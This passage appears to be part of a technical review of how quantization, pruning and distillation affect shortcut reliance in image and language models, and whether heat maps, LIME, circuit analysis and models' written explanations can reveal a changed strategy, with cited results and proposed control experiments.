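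The similarity measure must also be sensitive enough to detect changes in the maps. When Angelakis converted small medical networks to 8-bit form, the maps from before and after had a mean cosine similarity of 0.99996, but the mean overlap of their top 10% of patches was 0.969. Cosine similarity was not very sensitive to differences between these maps because all their values are positive.

Two controls would make a comparison between a quantized network and its original much easier to interpret. The first checks for false alarms. A researcher repeatedly adds random noise to the original's weights, drawn uniformly between minus half and plus half a rounding step. If the heat maps change as much as they did after quantization, while the class scores barely change on both normal and edited images, the heat map method is magnifying small errors.

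The second checks for missed changes. The researcher briefly trains a copy of the original network on photographs in which a copyright tag always accompanies a horse, stopping when removing the tag changes, say, 5% of the copy's answers. The copy then has a known change of strategy. If the copy's heat maps resemble the original's as closely as the quantized network's do, the comparison could not have detected a change of that size.

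## Whether compression makes shortcuts stronger

Researchers can test directly whether a network relies on a cue by changing the cue and seeing whether the answer changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they removed the copyright tag from a horse photograph. They can also collect images in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer, such as animals on unusual backgrounds, and compare the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on ordinary images. Neither test needs a heat map, so a failing explanation method can't distort the result. But compression often makes a network slightly worse at everything, and this alone can make a shortcut look stronger.

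### Animals on unusual backgrounds

The largest study of this kind is about quantization. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues quantized ten vision-language models with 16 different methods. A vision-language model such as CLIP turns both images and captions into lists of numbers, and classifies an image by finding the class name whose numbers match it best. The researchers tested the models on CounterAnimal, a collection of animal photographs in two parts, one with usual backgrounds and one with unusual backgrounds. If a model's accuracy is $A_N$ on the usual backgrounds and $A_C$ on the unusual ones, its relative gap is

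$$\frac{A_N - A_C}{A_N}.$$

The table gives the change in the relative gap after quantization, in percentage points. Activations had eight bits throughout.

| Method | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple post-training quantization | +2.6 | +2.8 | +12.5 |
| Quantization-aware training | +1.6 | +2.1 | +9.1 |
| Rotation with a learned step size | −0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) | +4.0 |

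Bouguerra and colleagues conclude that ordinary quantization makes these models rely more on backgrounds, and that the rotation-based method largely prevents this except at four bits. The rotation reduces the outliers that stretch a quantizer's range. For example, a suitable rotation turns the activations 8, 0, 0 and 0 into 4, 4, 4 and 4. These contain the same information but have half the maximum, so the step size can be half as large. The method then learns the best step size from 1,000 image-caption pairs.

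### Equal losses and a larger relative gap

The relative gap can grow even if a model loses the same amount of accuracy on both kinds of background. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on one kind and from 60% to 50% on the other, the relative gap rises from 20/80 = 25% to 20/70 = 28.6%. This rise of 3.6 points is larger than the 2.6 points in the table for simple quantization at eight bits.

The study also reports a second measure, called added vulnerability. It is the percentage of its original accuracy that a model loses on unusual backgrounds, minus the percentage it loses on usual ones. In the example it is 16.7 − 12.5 = 4.2 points, so it has the same weakness. In fact the two measures always have the same sign. Let $r$ be the original model's $A_C/A_N$, $\delta_N$ the fraction of accuracy lost on usual backgrounds and $V$ the added vulnerability. Then

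$$\text{change in relative gap} = \frac{r}{1-\delta_N}\,V.$$

This makes it possible to estimate how much accuracy the models lost. For simple quantization at four bits, the gap rose by 12.5 points and $V$ was 10.3. If the original accuracies were 80% on usual backgrounds and 60% on unusual ones, they fell to about 49% and 31%. These losses of 31 and 29 points give no sign of a stronger shortcut. If the original accuracies were 80% and 68%, they fell to about 56% and 41%, and the difference between the two accuracies widened from 12 points to 15. The estimates are rough because the published figures are averages over many models, but under either assumption the 4-bit models were much worse at recognising animals on both kinds of background.

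Differences in overall accuracy may also explain part of the rotation method's advantage. Across the study's accuracy tests, simple quantization lost more than 5% of the original accuracy in 62.0% of cases, while rotation with a learned step size never did. The rotation method's rise of 4.0 points at four bits could be the best evidence in the table, although it is the smallest of the three rises. If the method's accuracy loss stayed below 5% there too, equal losses from starting accuracies of 80% and 68% could raise the relative gap by only about 0.8 points.

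Using the plain difference in accuracy would only partly solve the problem, because that difference can grow even when the classifier relies on the background no more than before. Suppose the animal adds 3 points for the right answer, while a usual background adds 1 point and an unusual one subtracts 1, giving totals of 4 and 2. The classifier is right when the total is above zero. If random noise with a standard deviation of 2 disturbs the total, the classifier is right on 97.7% of images with usual backgrounds and 84.1% of those with unusual ones. If quantization raises the noise to 3, these figures fall to 90.9% and 74.8%. The difference grows from 13.6 to 16.1 points, although the classifier still gives the animal and the background the same weights. Images with a misleading background are closer to the point where the answer changes, so any damage affects them first.

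### Rounding noise and subtle features

Bouguerra and colleagues also propose a mechanism by which quantization could actually strengthen a shortcut. Just before classification, a vision-language model represents an image as several hundred numbers. Singular value decomposition finds combinations of these numbers and ranks them by how much they vary from image to image. A quantizer uses the same step size for strong and weak signals, so rounding adds a similar amount of noise to every combination. Noise with a variance of 0.01 is a hundred times weaker than a combination with a variance of 1, but as strong as one with a variance of 0.01.

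The researchers measured this on ImageNet photographs and found that the ratio of signal to rounding noise fell steadily from the most variable combinations to the least. Quantized models classified images better than the originals when using only the eight most variable combinations, but worse when using only those ranked below the first 64. The researchers argue that the subtle features separating an animal from its surroundings lie among the less variable combinations, so a quantized model relies on the background instead.

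The mechanism fits another of their results. Quantization made the models more robust to artificial noise and blur, by 8.9% on average, and slightly less robust to sketches and other changes of style, as one would expect if rounding removed fine detail. But the measurements don't show that backgrounds lie among the highly variable combinations and animals among the others. Some shortcuts are also fine details. A small copyright tag, for example, might produce only a weak signal, in which case rounding should weaken the shortcut. The mechanism therefore predicts that quantization strengthens some shortcuts and weakens others, depending on how much of the representation's variation they cause.

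### The images that pruning affects most

The idea that compression does uneven damage goes back to Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and looked for images on which the pruned and unpruned networks differed in their most common answer. On ImageNet, removing 90% of a ResNet-50's weights lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6% and changed the most common answer for about 10% of the test images. Accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes changed significantly more or less than the average.

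The affected images were hard to classify, and even an unpruned network got only 39.8% of them right. In a study, 85 participants judged that 59% of the affected images showed several objects, compared with 40% of the other images. They also judged that 44% required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. One in five affected images had a wrong or inadequate label.

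The results for light compression are much weaker. Storing weights as 16-bit numbers should hardly affect a network, but it changed the most common answer for 2,019 images, more than the 1,819 for 30% pruning. It also affected 58 classes significantly, when about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass the test by chance. Since the researchers trained a separate group of networks for each method, retraining alone seems to change the answer for about 2,000 images. Eight-bit quantization affected 119 or 144 classes, depending on the method, so its effect did vary somewhat between classes, though far less than the effect of heavy pruning.

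The study shows that compression harms borderline cases first, the same effect as in the example with added noise. This doesn't show that pruned networks use shortcuts more. A photograph of a canoe and a paddle is difficult because either label would be reasonable, not because the background misleads the network. Anyone who tests a compressed network on unusual images has to separate harm to borderline cases from a change in what the network relies on.

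### Shortcuts in compressed language models

The clearest evidence that compression can strengthen a shortcut comes from language models. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, studied BERT, an early language model with 109 million parameters. One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. In ordinary training data, a second sentence that repeats the first one's words usually follows from it, so a model can do well by comparing words. A test set called HANS contains 30,000 artificial pairs for which this shortcut fails. For example, "the lawyer thanked the judge" has the same words as "the judge thanked the lawyer" but does not follow from it. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

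| Model | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy on HANS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original BERT | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| 20% of weights pruned | 84.4% | 55.5% |
| 40% pruned | 84.0% | 54.7% |
| 60% pruned | 83.4% | 52.8% |
| 70% pruned | 81.8% | 52.2% |
| DistilBERT (distilled, six layers) | 82.3% | 51.2% |
| Six layers, trained without distillation | 81.6% | 52.2% |

At 40% pruning, accuracy on ordinary pairs was almost unchanged but accuracy on HANS fell by five points, so an equal loss on both can't explain the result. Random variation also seems insufficient, because three models with the same number of attention heads removed in different ways all scored below the original on HANS, between 53.7% and 55.5%. The researchers pruned BERT while it was learning the task from data that contained the shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing weights after training would have had the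 same effect.

Du and colleagues also say that distillation itself contributes to the problem. The last two rows give little support to this, because a model of the same size trained without distillation did almost as badly. Pruning had a smaller effect on their other two tasks. On a fact-checking task, 60% pruning lowered accuracy by 2.0 and 1.2 points, or about 14 and 9 answers, on two shortcut-free test sets of 712 claims.

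Their best-known result comes from dividing ordinary sentence pairs into easy ones, which a model can answer with a shortcut, and hard ones. The accuracy gap between the two was 16.1 points at 40% pruning and 22.7 points at 85%. This is weaker evidence than the HANS result, because the model had lost a lot of accuracy overall at 85%, and it would start failing on hard examples first whatever it relied on.

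Recent work on larger models looks at stereotypes, which can act as a shortcut when a question doesn't give enough information. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) tested quantized versions of Mistral-7B, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5 on multiple-choice questions with three options, one of which was "unknown". With fewer bits, the models chose "unknown" less often and stereotyped answers more often. Random guessing would give the stereotyped answer a third of the time. At three bits, Mistral-7B exceeded that rate, Phi-3.5 almost reached it, and Qwen2.5 stayed well below it. The paper takes the results for Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5 as evidence that they actively preferred the stereotype. But a model that stopped answering "unknown" and chose at random between the other two options would give the stereotyped answer half the time, so it is better to compare how often the models chose the stereotyped answer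 and the other wrong answer. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) found a similar rise with pruning, across 39 combinations of model, method and pruning level, and its results need the same comparison.

### Small networks that avoid shortcuts

Other research suggests that a smaller network may rely on shortcuts less. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks of different sizes to tell whether people in photographs had blond hair. Most blond people in the training set were women, so gender was a useful shortcut, and blond men were the smallest group. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the test images in its worst group. The widest networks were more accurate on average but misclassified more than 60% of the images in their worst group. On the waterbird task, the worst-group error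 was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit the training data perfectly.

One explanation is that a large network can use the shortcut for most of the training images and memorise the exceptions. A small network can't memorise them all, so it must find a feature that works for all the images. In experiments on artificial data, larger models did worse on the exceptions when 90% of the examples followed the shortcut, but better when only half did.

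The result depends on training that counts each group equally, whatever its size. Under ordinary training, the exceptions are too few to matter much, and networks of every size did badly on them. The fine-tuning that usually follows pruning is ordinary training, so Sagawa and colleagues give no reason to expect ordinary compression to remove a shortcut. Their small networks also couldn't fit the training data. The narrowest one still got 12.4% of the training images wrong in its worst group, and an engineer would normally stop compressing well before that. The study does refute the idea that limited capacity necessarily pushes a network towards shortcuts.

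In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that the learning rate, which determines how far the weights move at each training step, affects both how much a network relies on shortcuts and how well it tolerates compression. On image sets with a built-in shortcut, such as digits whose colour usually matches their value, networks trained with a high learning rate relied less on the shortcut and kept more of their accuracy when the researchers removed 10% to 90% of their filters. Integrated gradients heat maps for these networks also showed more of the attribution on the digit or object and less on the shortcut.

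The proposed reason is that networks learn the easy shortcut first, and a high learning rate makes their scores grow quickly, so they become confidently wrong about exceptions to the shortcut. Suppose a network follows the shortcut and one training image in 40 is an exception. If the right class's score is ahead by 1 on ordinary images and behind by 1 on exceptions, the exceptions account for about 10% of the usual training loss. If the scores are five times larger, the exceptions account for 95%, so training pushes the network strongly away from the shortcut.

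This doesn't mean that pruning makes a network more robust, since the learning rate shaped the network before pruning. But Barsbey and colleagues measured accuracy after pruning, on test images where the shortcut no longer helped. If pruning had made the high-learning-rate networks depend much more on colour, for example, they would have lost accuracy on these images. The effect of compression may therefore depend on how much the original network relied on the shortcut, and studies that use a single original network can't detect this.

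### Better subnetworks that ordinary pruning misses

A network that relies on a shortcut often contains a smaller network that relies on it less. Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon*, showed that such subnetworks typically exist in ordinarily trained networks and work without fine-tuning. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, needed only the biased training data and labels for the shortcut to find them. They trained a network on handwritten digits whose background colour matched the digit 99.7% of the time. Its accuracy on test images with colours unrelated to the digit was 66.1%, and rose to 90.8% after they removed about a third of the network and left the remaining weights unchanged.

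Ordinary pruning didn't find these subnetworks. De Moura Matos and colleagues removed the filters with the smallest weights from a network trained on images whose colours matched the class 99% of the time. At every pruning level, accuracy on test images with unrelated colours was no higher than the original network's. On distorted photographs where the type of distortion matched the class at least 99% of the time, the subnetworks found by their own method also did no better than the original unless the researchers trained them further.

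Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, explain why ordinary pruning fails. (They are a different group from the one that matched heat maps.) They consider a classifier with one reliable feature, which always agrees with the label, and several spurious features. Each spurious feature agrees with the label with probability $p$ in the training data but only half the time in the test data. Pruning keeps the weight of the reliable feature with probability $\pi_0$ and that of spurious feature $i$ with probability $\pi_i$. If $\alpha_i$ is the size of the spurious weight divided by the size of the reliable one, the training error is at most

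$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2\big(\pi_0 + (2p-1)\sum_i \alpha_i\pi_i\big)^2}{4\sum_i\alpha_i^2 + 1}\right),$$

and the test error is at most

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2\pi_0^2}{4\sum_i\alpha_i^2 + 1}\right).$$

Keeping a spurious weight lowers the upper limit on the training error but not the one on the test error. With $p = 0.95$, the factor $2p - 1$ is 0.9, so a spurious weight as large as the reliable one counts 90% as much toward the training limit. A method that chooses weights by their effect on the training loss will therefore tend to keep it. Because the proof compares upper limits rather than the errors themselves, it shows the direction of this incentive but not its strength in a real network. Magnitude pruning doesn't use the training loss, but if the network depends on a shortcut, the shortcut's weights are probably not among the small ones it removes.

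The incentive disappears if the training data contain enough exceptions. In the model, for $p = 0.95$, reversing the spurious features in about 47% of cases is enough, because they then agree with the label only half the time. Park, Lee and colleagues approximate this by finding likely exceptions and giving them more weight when choosing what to prune. The table gives accuracy on test images in which the shortcut is useless.

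| Task | Exceptions in training | Unpruned | Pruned with the ordinary loss | Pruned with exceptions emphasised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured digits | 0.5% | 62.4% | 61.0% | 93.4% |
| Coloured digits | 5% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| Distorted photographs | 0.5% | 22.0% | 23.9% | 35.9% |
| Distorted photographs | 5% | 45.7% | 47.0% | 56.2% |

In the column for the ordinary loss, pruning changed accuracy by less than two points, sometimes up and sometimes down. For these tasks, pruning with the ordinary loss neither removed the shortcut nor made it noticeably stronger. The large gains in the last column come partly from further training that also emphasised the exceptions. In a separate test on coloured digits, such training raised accuracy from 43.1% to 79.3% without pruning, and pruning raised it further to 88.0%.

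Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion with a different mathematical argument in *Exploring Optimal Substructure for Out-of-distribution Generalization via Feature-targeted Model Pruning*. They show that training on a full biased data set, with or without pruning, pulls a network towards the majority's features. Overall accuracy reveals little about such differences. In *Out of Spuriousity* (2024), which also used pruning designed to remove shortcuts, average accuracy on the hair-colour task hardly changed until the researchers had pruned 70% of the weights. Accuracy in the worst group varied much more and was highest when they had pruned 40% to 50%.

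### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have applied relevance propagation to a known Clever Hans classifier before and after quantizing or pruning it, although the materials for one have existed for years. *Pruning by Explaining* (2019) suggested, as future work, using heat maps to see what pruning changes and to avoid Clever Hans effects. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained a VGG16 network on PASCAL VOC 2007, and the copyright tag again received high relevance for "horse". The paper computed relevance under many slightly different versions of the weights. In the example it shows, the tag was still highly relevant in a map made from relevance values near the bottom of each pixel's range. This suggests that the shortcut could survive the small changes caused by rounding, but it is only one picture.

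The researcher would first train several copies of a network from different seeds, on photographs in which the tag appears on, say, 20%, 50% or 90% of the horses and rarely on anything else, so that the original networks rely on the tag to different degrees. The researcher would then quantize each one to eight and four bits, with and without retraining, and prune 30%, 60% and 90% of its weights, with and without fine-tuning. As a control, an uncompressed copy would receive the same extra training.

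The test images need to break the link between tag and horse. Delzer and Bender deliberately kept the shortcut in their validation images, as often happens in practice, and found that having so few exceptions made it hard to choose reliable models. The researcher can avoid this problem by making three versions of each horse photograph: one with the tag, one without it, and one with the tag but with the horse covered. The tag effect is the drop in the class score when the tag is removed, and the horse effect is the drop when the horse is covered. Dividing the tag effect by the horse effect gives a measure that stays the same if compression merely halves every score.

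In the toy horse detector, this ratio is 0.60 for the original network. It rises to 0.90 for the pruned version, which came to depend on the tag, and falls to 0.50 for the rounded version, which moved further from depending on it. The researcher should also count how many answers change when the tag disappears, because the ratio may rise without changing any answers. If 10% of answers change across 500 photographs, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a doubling to 20% would be easy to detect.

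Next, the researcher would compute heat maps for every network with the same composite of rules and record the share of relevance that falls on the tag. If this share rises and falls with the ratio from the edited images, relevance propagation can detect a strengthened shortcut. If only the ratio changes, the heat maps have missed a real change, and if only the share changes, they have given a false alarm.

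A second shortcut would help decide between the explanations. Suppose the training photographs also have a green tint that usually appears with horses. The tint affects the whole image, and the researcher can check whether it causes more of the variation in the network's representation than the tag does. If it does, and rounding noise works as Bouguerra and colleagues propose, quantization without retraining should make the network rely more on the tint and less on the tag. If compression makes networks rely on the simplest cues, reliance on both should rise as the network gets smaller. If light pruning concentrates a network on its strongest features, the result should depend on how strong each shortcut was before pruning. If most of the change comes from further training on biased data, the uncompressed copy should change about as much as the compressed ones.

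## Whether matching explanations show that the strategy survived

In the study by Rabbi and colleagues, DenseNet161's LIME maps at 8 bits had a correlation of 0.987 with the original network's. A correlation this high doesn't prove that the compressed network still relies on the same evidence. The test images may lack the one feature that the two networks treat differently, or the networks may process the same pixels in different ways, which could matter on other images.

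### A feature missing from the test images

The toy horse detector adds the outputs of two hidden units, with output weights of 1.0 for the outline-and-texture unit and 0.6 for the copyright-tag unit. Suppose compression raises the tag unit's output weight to 1.0, as rounding only these two weights to whole numbers would do. The detector still answers "horse" when the sum is above 0.8.

| Features present | Original output | Altered output | Original answer | Altered answer |
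| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outline | 0.60 | 0.60 | not horse | not horse |
| Texture | 0.30 | 0.30 | not horse | not horse |
| Outline and texture | 0.90 | 0.90 | horse | horse |
| Outline and tag | 1.14 | 1.50 | horse | horse |
| Texture and tag | 0.84 | 1.20 | horse | horse |
| All three | 1.44 | 1.80 | horse | horse |
| Tag alone | 0.54 | 0.90 | not horse | horse |

On any image without a tag, the tag's hidden unit outputs zero, so its output weight has no effect. The two networks therefore give identical outputs on these images, and relevance propagation gives identical heat maps under any rule. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients with a black baseline would also each give the same heat map for both networks, because neither method adds a tag to an image that lacks one. But the altered network classifies a tag on an empty background as a horse.

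Heat maps of tagged horses would show the change only faintly. When all three features are present, the tag's share of the relevance rises from 37.5% to 50%, but the cosine similarity between the two maps is still 0.97. The answer changes only for a picture of the tag alone, which no ordinary collection of horse photographs would contain.

Matching heat maps are evidence only about the features in the images tested. If one photograph in a thousand contains a tag, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. Du and colleagues' pruned language models did as well as the original on ordinary sentence pairs but worse on pairs where the shortcut failed, so testing only ordinary examples can miss a real change. The original network may also have a hidden Clever Hans strategy that none of the available images trigger, and compression could strengthen it unnoticed.

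### The circuit that finds the indirect object

Even if the images contain every relevant feature, two networks can process the same features in different internal steps. In the toy detector, we could replace $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.6h + 0.3t)$ with two units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.6h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.3t)$, and add their outputs. For inputs of 0 or 1, the scores and relevances stay the same. But for $h = -1$ and $t = 1$, the single unit gives 0 and the pair gives 0.3.

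Language models provide better evidence on this point than image networks because researchers have worked out some of their circuits, the groups of parts that carry out particular tasks. For example, the sentence "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" should continue with "Anna", the indirect object. Earlier research found that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, predicts this word using 26 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Some detect that one name occurs twice, others suppress that name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

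Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30%, 50% or 70% of GPT-2's attention heads, or of the neurons that process each word position separately, and did not retrain the model. The table gives their results for removing the heads or neurons with the smallest weights. The lead is the right name's score minus the wrong name's, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

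| Removed | Accuracy | Lead of the right name | Name movers' contribution, relative to original | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 94.8% | 2.94 | 100% | 11.5 |
| 30% of heads | 51.4% | 0.20 | 9% | 23.4 |
| 50% of heads | 45.7% | −0.20 | 0% | 41.2 |
| 70% of heads | 47.9% | −0.11 | 0% | 83.8 |
| 30% of neurons | 17.7% | −2.48 | −31% | 74.6 |
| 50% of neurons | 33.7% | −1.32 | −11% | 262.3 |
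| 70% of neurons | 42.2% | −0.69 | −4% | 18,934 |

Pruning 30% of the heads removed 10 of the circuit's 26 heads. At 50%, the name movers contributed nothing and the model did no better than guessing. Pruning neurons left all 26 heads in place, but at 30% the name movers copied the wrong name. One of them gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and only 5% to the correct one. As more neurons were pruned, this bias towards the wrong name weakened and accuracy moved back towards chance.

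Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, so it revealed this failure, although Faumi and Sumanathilaka warn that it can miss such failures. A check that the circuit's heads still existed would have missed the reversal. Perplexity was misleading too, because a model with 30% of its heads removed at random had worse perplexity (140.1) but named the right person more often (36.4% of the time). The study therefore shows that intact parts can produce the opposite result when their inputs change, but it doesn't provide a case in which the behaviour survived while the computation changed.

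The cause of the reversal is also uncertain. The paper says that pruning removed the largest neurons, which the heads needed to locate the right name, but the procedure it describes removes the neurons with the smallest input weights. The study also covers only one small model with one random seed.

A heat map that shows only absolute values, without their signs, could miss the reversal. The two names probably matter most both before and after pruning, so the map could look much the same even though the model now prefers the wrong name.

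The pruned models failed differently on different tasks. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also tested sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. Accuracy on this task was 66.1% after removing the 30% of attention heads with the smallest weights, but 0.2% after removing 30% of neurons. The task relies mainly on neurons, whereas identifying indirect objects relies mainly on attention heads. A match on one task is therefore weak evidence about another, even within the same model.

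In *What Survives Distillation?*, the same researchers, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), found a case closer to the one we need. DistilGPT-2, which has six layers instead of GPT-2's twelve, was right on 87.3% of the year sentences, compared with 94.0% for GPT-2. A head in its layer 4 attended to the words in almost the same pattern as the comparison head in GPT-2's layer 9 (a correlation of 0.945). The student thus seems to use the same evidence in a similar way at a different depth, which the paper calls active remapping. A simpler explanation is that the student inherited the head, since DistilGPT-2 started from copies of every other GPT-2 layer and the two heads have the same number within their layers. On indirect objects, DistilGPT-2 was right only 35.2% of the time.

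### Compensation inside the network

A compressed network can also keep its output because one part makes up for damage to another. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this on the indirect-object task. They added up the fall in the damaged heads' direct contributions to the right name's lead over the wrong one, then subtracted the fall in the lead itself. The result is the amount that the rest of the network restored.

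They quantized ten important heads of Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, to 4 bits. The heads' contribution to the lead fell by 1.70 points, but the lead itself fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the network made up about two thirds of the loss. Some of this compensation came from heads that normally lower the score of a name the model is about to predict. When the signal for that name weakens, they lower it by less. The researchers deliberately used a poor quantizer, so the numbers illustrate the effect but don't predict what an engineer would see with a good one.

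This is direct evidence that a network can change considerably inside while its output stays nearly the same. LIME would be especially likely to miss such a change because it uses only outputs, so it could detect the loss of 0.54 but not the loss of 1.70.

Compensation also weakened as models grew. With a better quantizer, 55% of the damaged heads' loss reached the output in Pythia-410M and 91% in the 12-billion-parameter version, though the trend was uneven in between. So even if a small model tolerates a quantizer, a larger one may not.

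*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) examined internal features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many simpler components. Gupta and colleagues report its main result, that rounding Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits degraded 18.7% of the active features even though perplexity improved. A degraded feature doesn't necessarily mean that the model depends on different words, because the autoencoder stayed fixed during the comparison and may fit the rounded activations less well.

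### Stable top words and unstable faithfulness

Tropeano and colleagues removed attention layers from language models and compared the words that LIME ranked highest before and after. They computed the share of the top 5, 10 or 20 words that appeared in both lists. For Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions, this overlap stayed close to 1 after they removed one layer, then fell as they removed more. LIME scored the words of the standard prompt as well as those of the question, so some of the overlap may come from words that appear in every prompt.

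Llama-3 8B on yes-or-no questions is the clearest case of faithfulness changing while accuracy held steady. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the model's confidence after removing the highest-ranked words (higher is better). Sufficiency is the average drop when only those words remain (lower is better).

| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
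| 0 | 82.1% | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 82.0% | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 82.2% | 0.342 | 0.125 |

With one layer removed, LIME's top words apparently had little effect on the answer, but with three more removed, they mattered almost as much as in the full model. It would be strange if the first cut gave the model a new strategy and the next three restored the old one. Comprehensiveness also dips and recovers for Llama-3 on all four of the other question-answering and inference tasks, mostly by smaller amounts. This makes chance on one data set an unlikely explanation, and suggests a peculiarity of the model with one layer removed or of how LIME worked on it.

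The near-perfect overlap and the large swing come from different models and tasks. For Mistral on the science questions, comprehensiveness rose only from 0.266 to 0.276 after one layer. These results don't establish that the same top words can become irrelevant to the same model's answers, but they show why a stable list of words also needs a faithfulness test.

Agreement with human judgement cannot replace that test. Tropeano and colleagues asked four people to mark the relevant words in a small number of examples. LIME's agreement with these marks stayed fairly stable under pruning, while faithfulness varied.

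### A language model's account of its own reasons

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can also generate a written explanation of its answer. Relevance propagation computes a heat map from the activations that produced the answer, whereas a written explanation is further output from the same model. Quantization could make the explanation worse without changing what the answer depends on, or change what the answer depends on while the explanation remains convincing.

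*Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) found no consistent direction in how quantization affects explanations. People judged the quantized model's explanations worse in some settings and better in others. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus et al., 2026) tested more models, six with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and found a modest decline on average, with average losses in faithfulness of up to 3.9%.

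The study used two tests of faithfulness for written explanations. In one, the researchers planted a bias towards a certain answer in the examples that preceded a question, then checked whether the explanation reflected it. The other, CC-SHAP, computes how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns on a scale from −1 to 1.

The planted-bias test and CC-SHAP can disagree sharply. When GPTQ compressed the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 4 bits, the share of explanations that passed the planted-bias test on a sentence-inference task fell from 90.0% to 41.8%, while the CC-SHAP score rose from 0.82 to 0.90. With another 4-bit method, the same model scored 93.0% on the planted-bias test, so the number of bits alone can't explain the fall.

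A high CC-SHAP score before and after compression also doesn't show that the strategy survived. The score compares how much a model relies on each input word for its answer and for its explanation. If compression shifted both from one set of words to another, the score could stay the same. To detect the shift, a researcher would have to compare the original and quantized models' attributions for the answer.

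### Several circuits for one behaviour

So far we have assumed that a network has one internal computation for a task, which compression either keeps or changes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on a network small enough to search completely. It had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 different circuits that each did the task perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 consistent ways. If two people analysed the network and each reported a single circuit, they could easily conclude that they had analysed different networks.

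Larger models have the same problem. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that could each do the indirect-object task on their own, and penalised each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and chose the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is small but about twice what chance would give.

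It is less clear whether GPT-2 normally uses both circuits. When the researchers deleted only one circuit, accuracy fell to about 46%, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are vital or the rest of the network interferes with the remaining circuit. A circuit that works in isolation may therefore be unable to replace the other inside the full model.

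Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, changed neurons inside otherwise complete models. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, which often changed the answer, for example from "Paris" to "France". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons. In 17 of the 28 questions where replacing the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the data.

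Two different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but those found with rare words generally worked on common words and vice versa. Repeating the search with words of the same frequency also gave different circuits. So if the circuit found in a compressed network differs from the one found in the original, the difference may come from the search. Running the search several times on the original would show how much the circuits vary without compression.

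Other studies found differences that did matter. The alternative circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits for slightly different versions of the same task and tested each circuit on the other version. Both circuits worked on the other version in only 43 of 136 pairs. One network may use several computations for what a person would call one task, so explanations that match on one wording might not match on another.

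Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require describing the computation. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task. Two networks count as equivalent if variants of the same network resemble each other no more than they resemble the other network. The score runs from 0 to 1. On a task involving indirect objects, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two.

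Their artificial examples show why the answer depends on whether the exact procedure matters to the person asking. They built networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some networks sorted the list first, in several different ways, and others counted to find duplicates. Pairs of networks that both sorted, but by different procedures, had an average score of 0.43, compared with 0.01 for pairs of a sorting network and a counting network.

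### Strategies defined by the input

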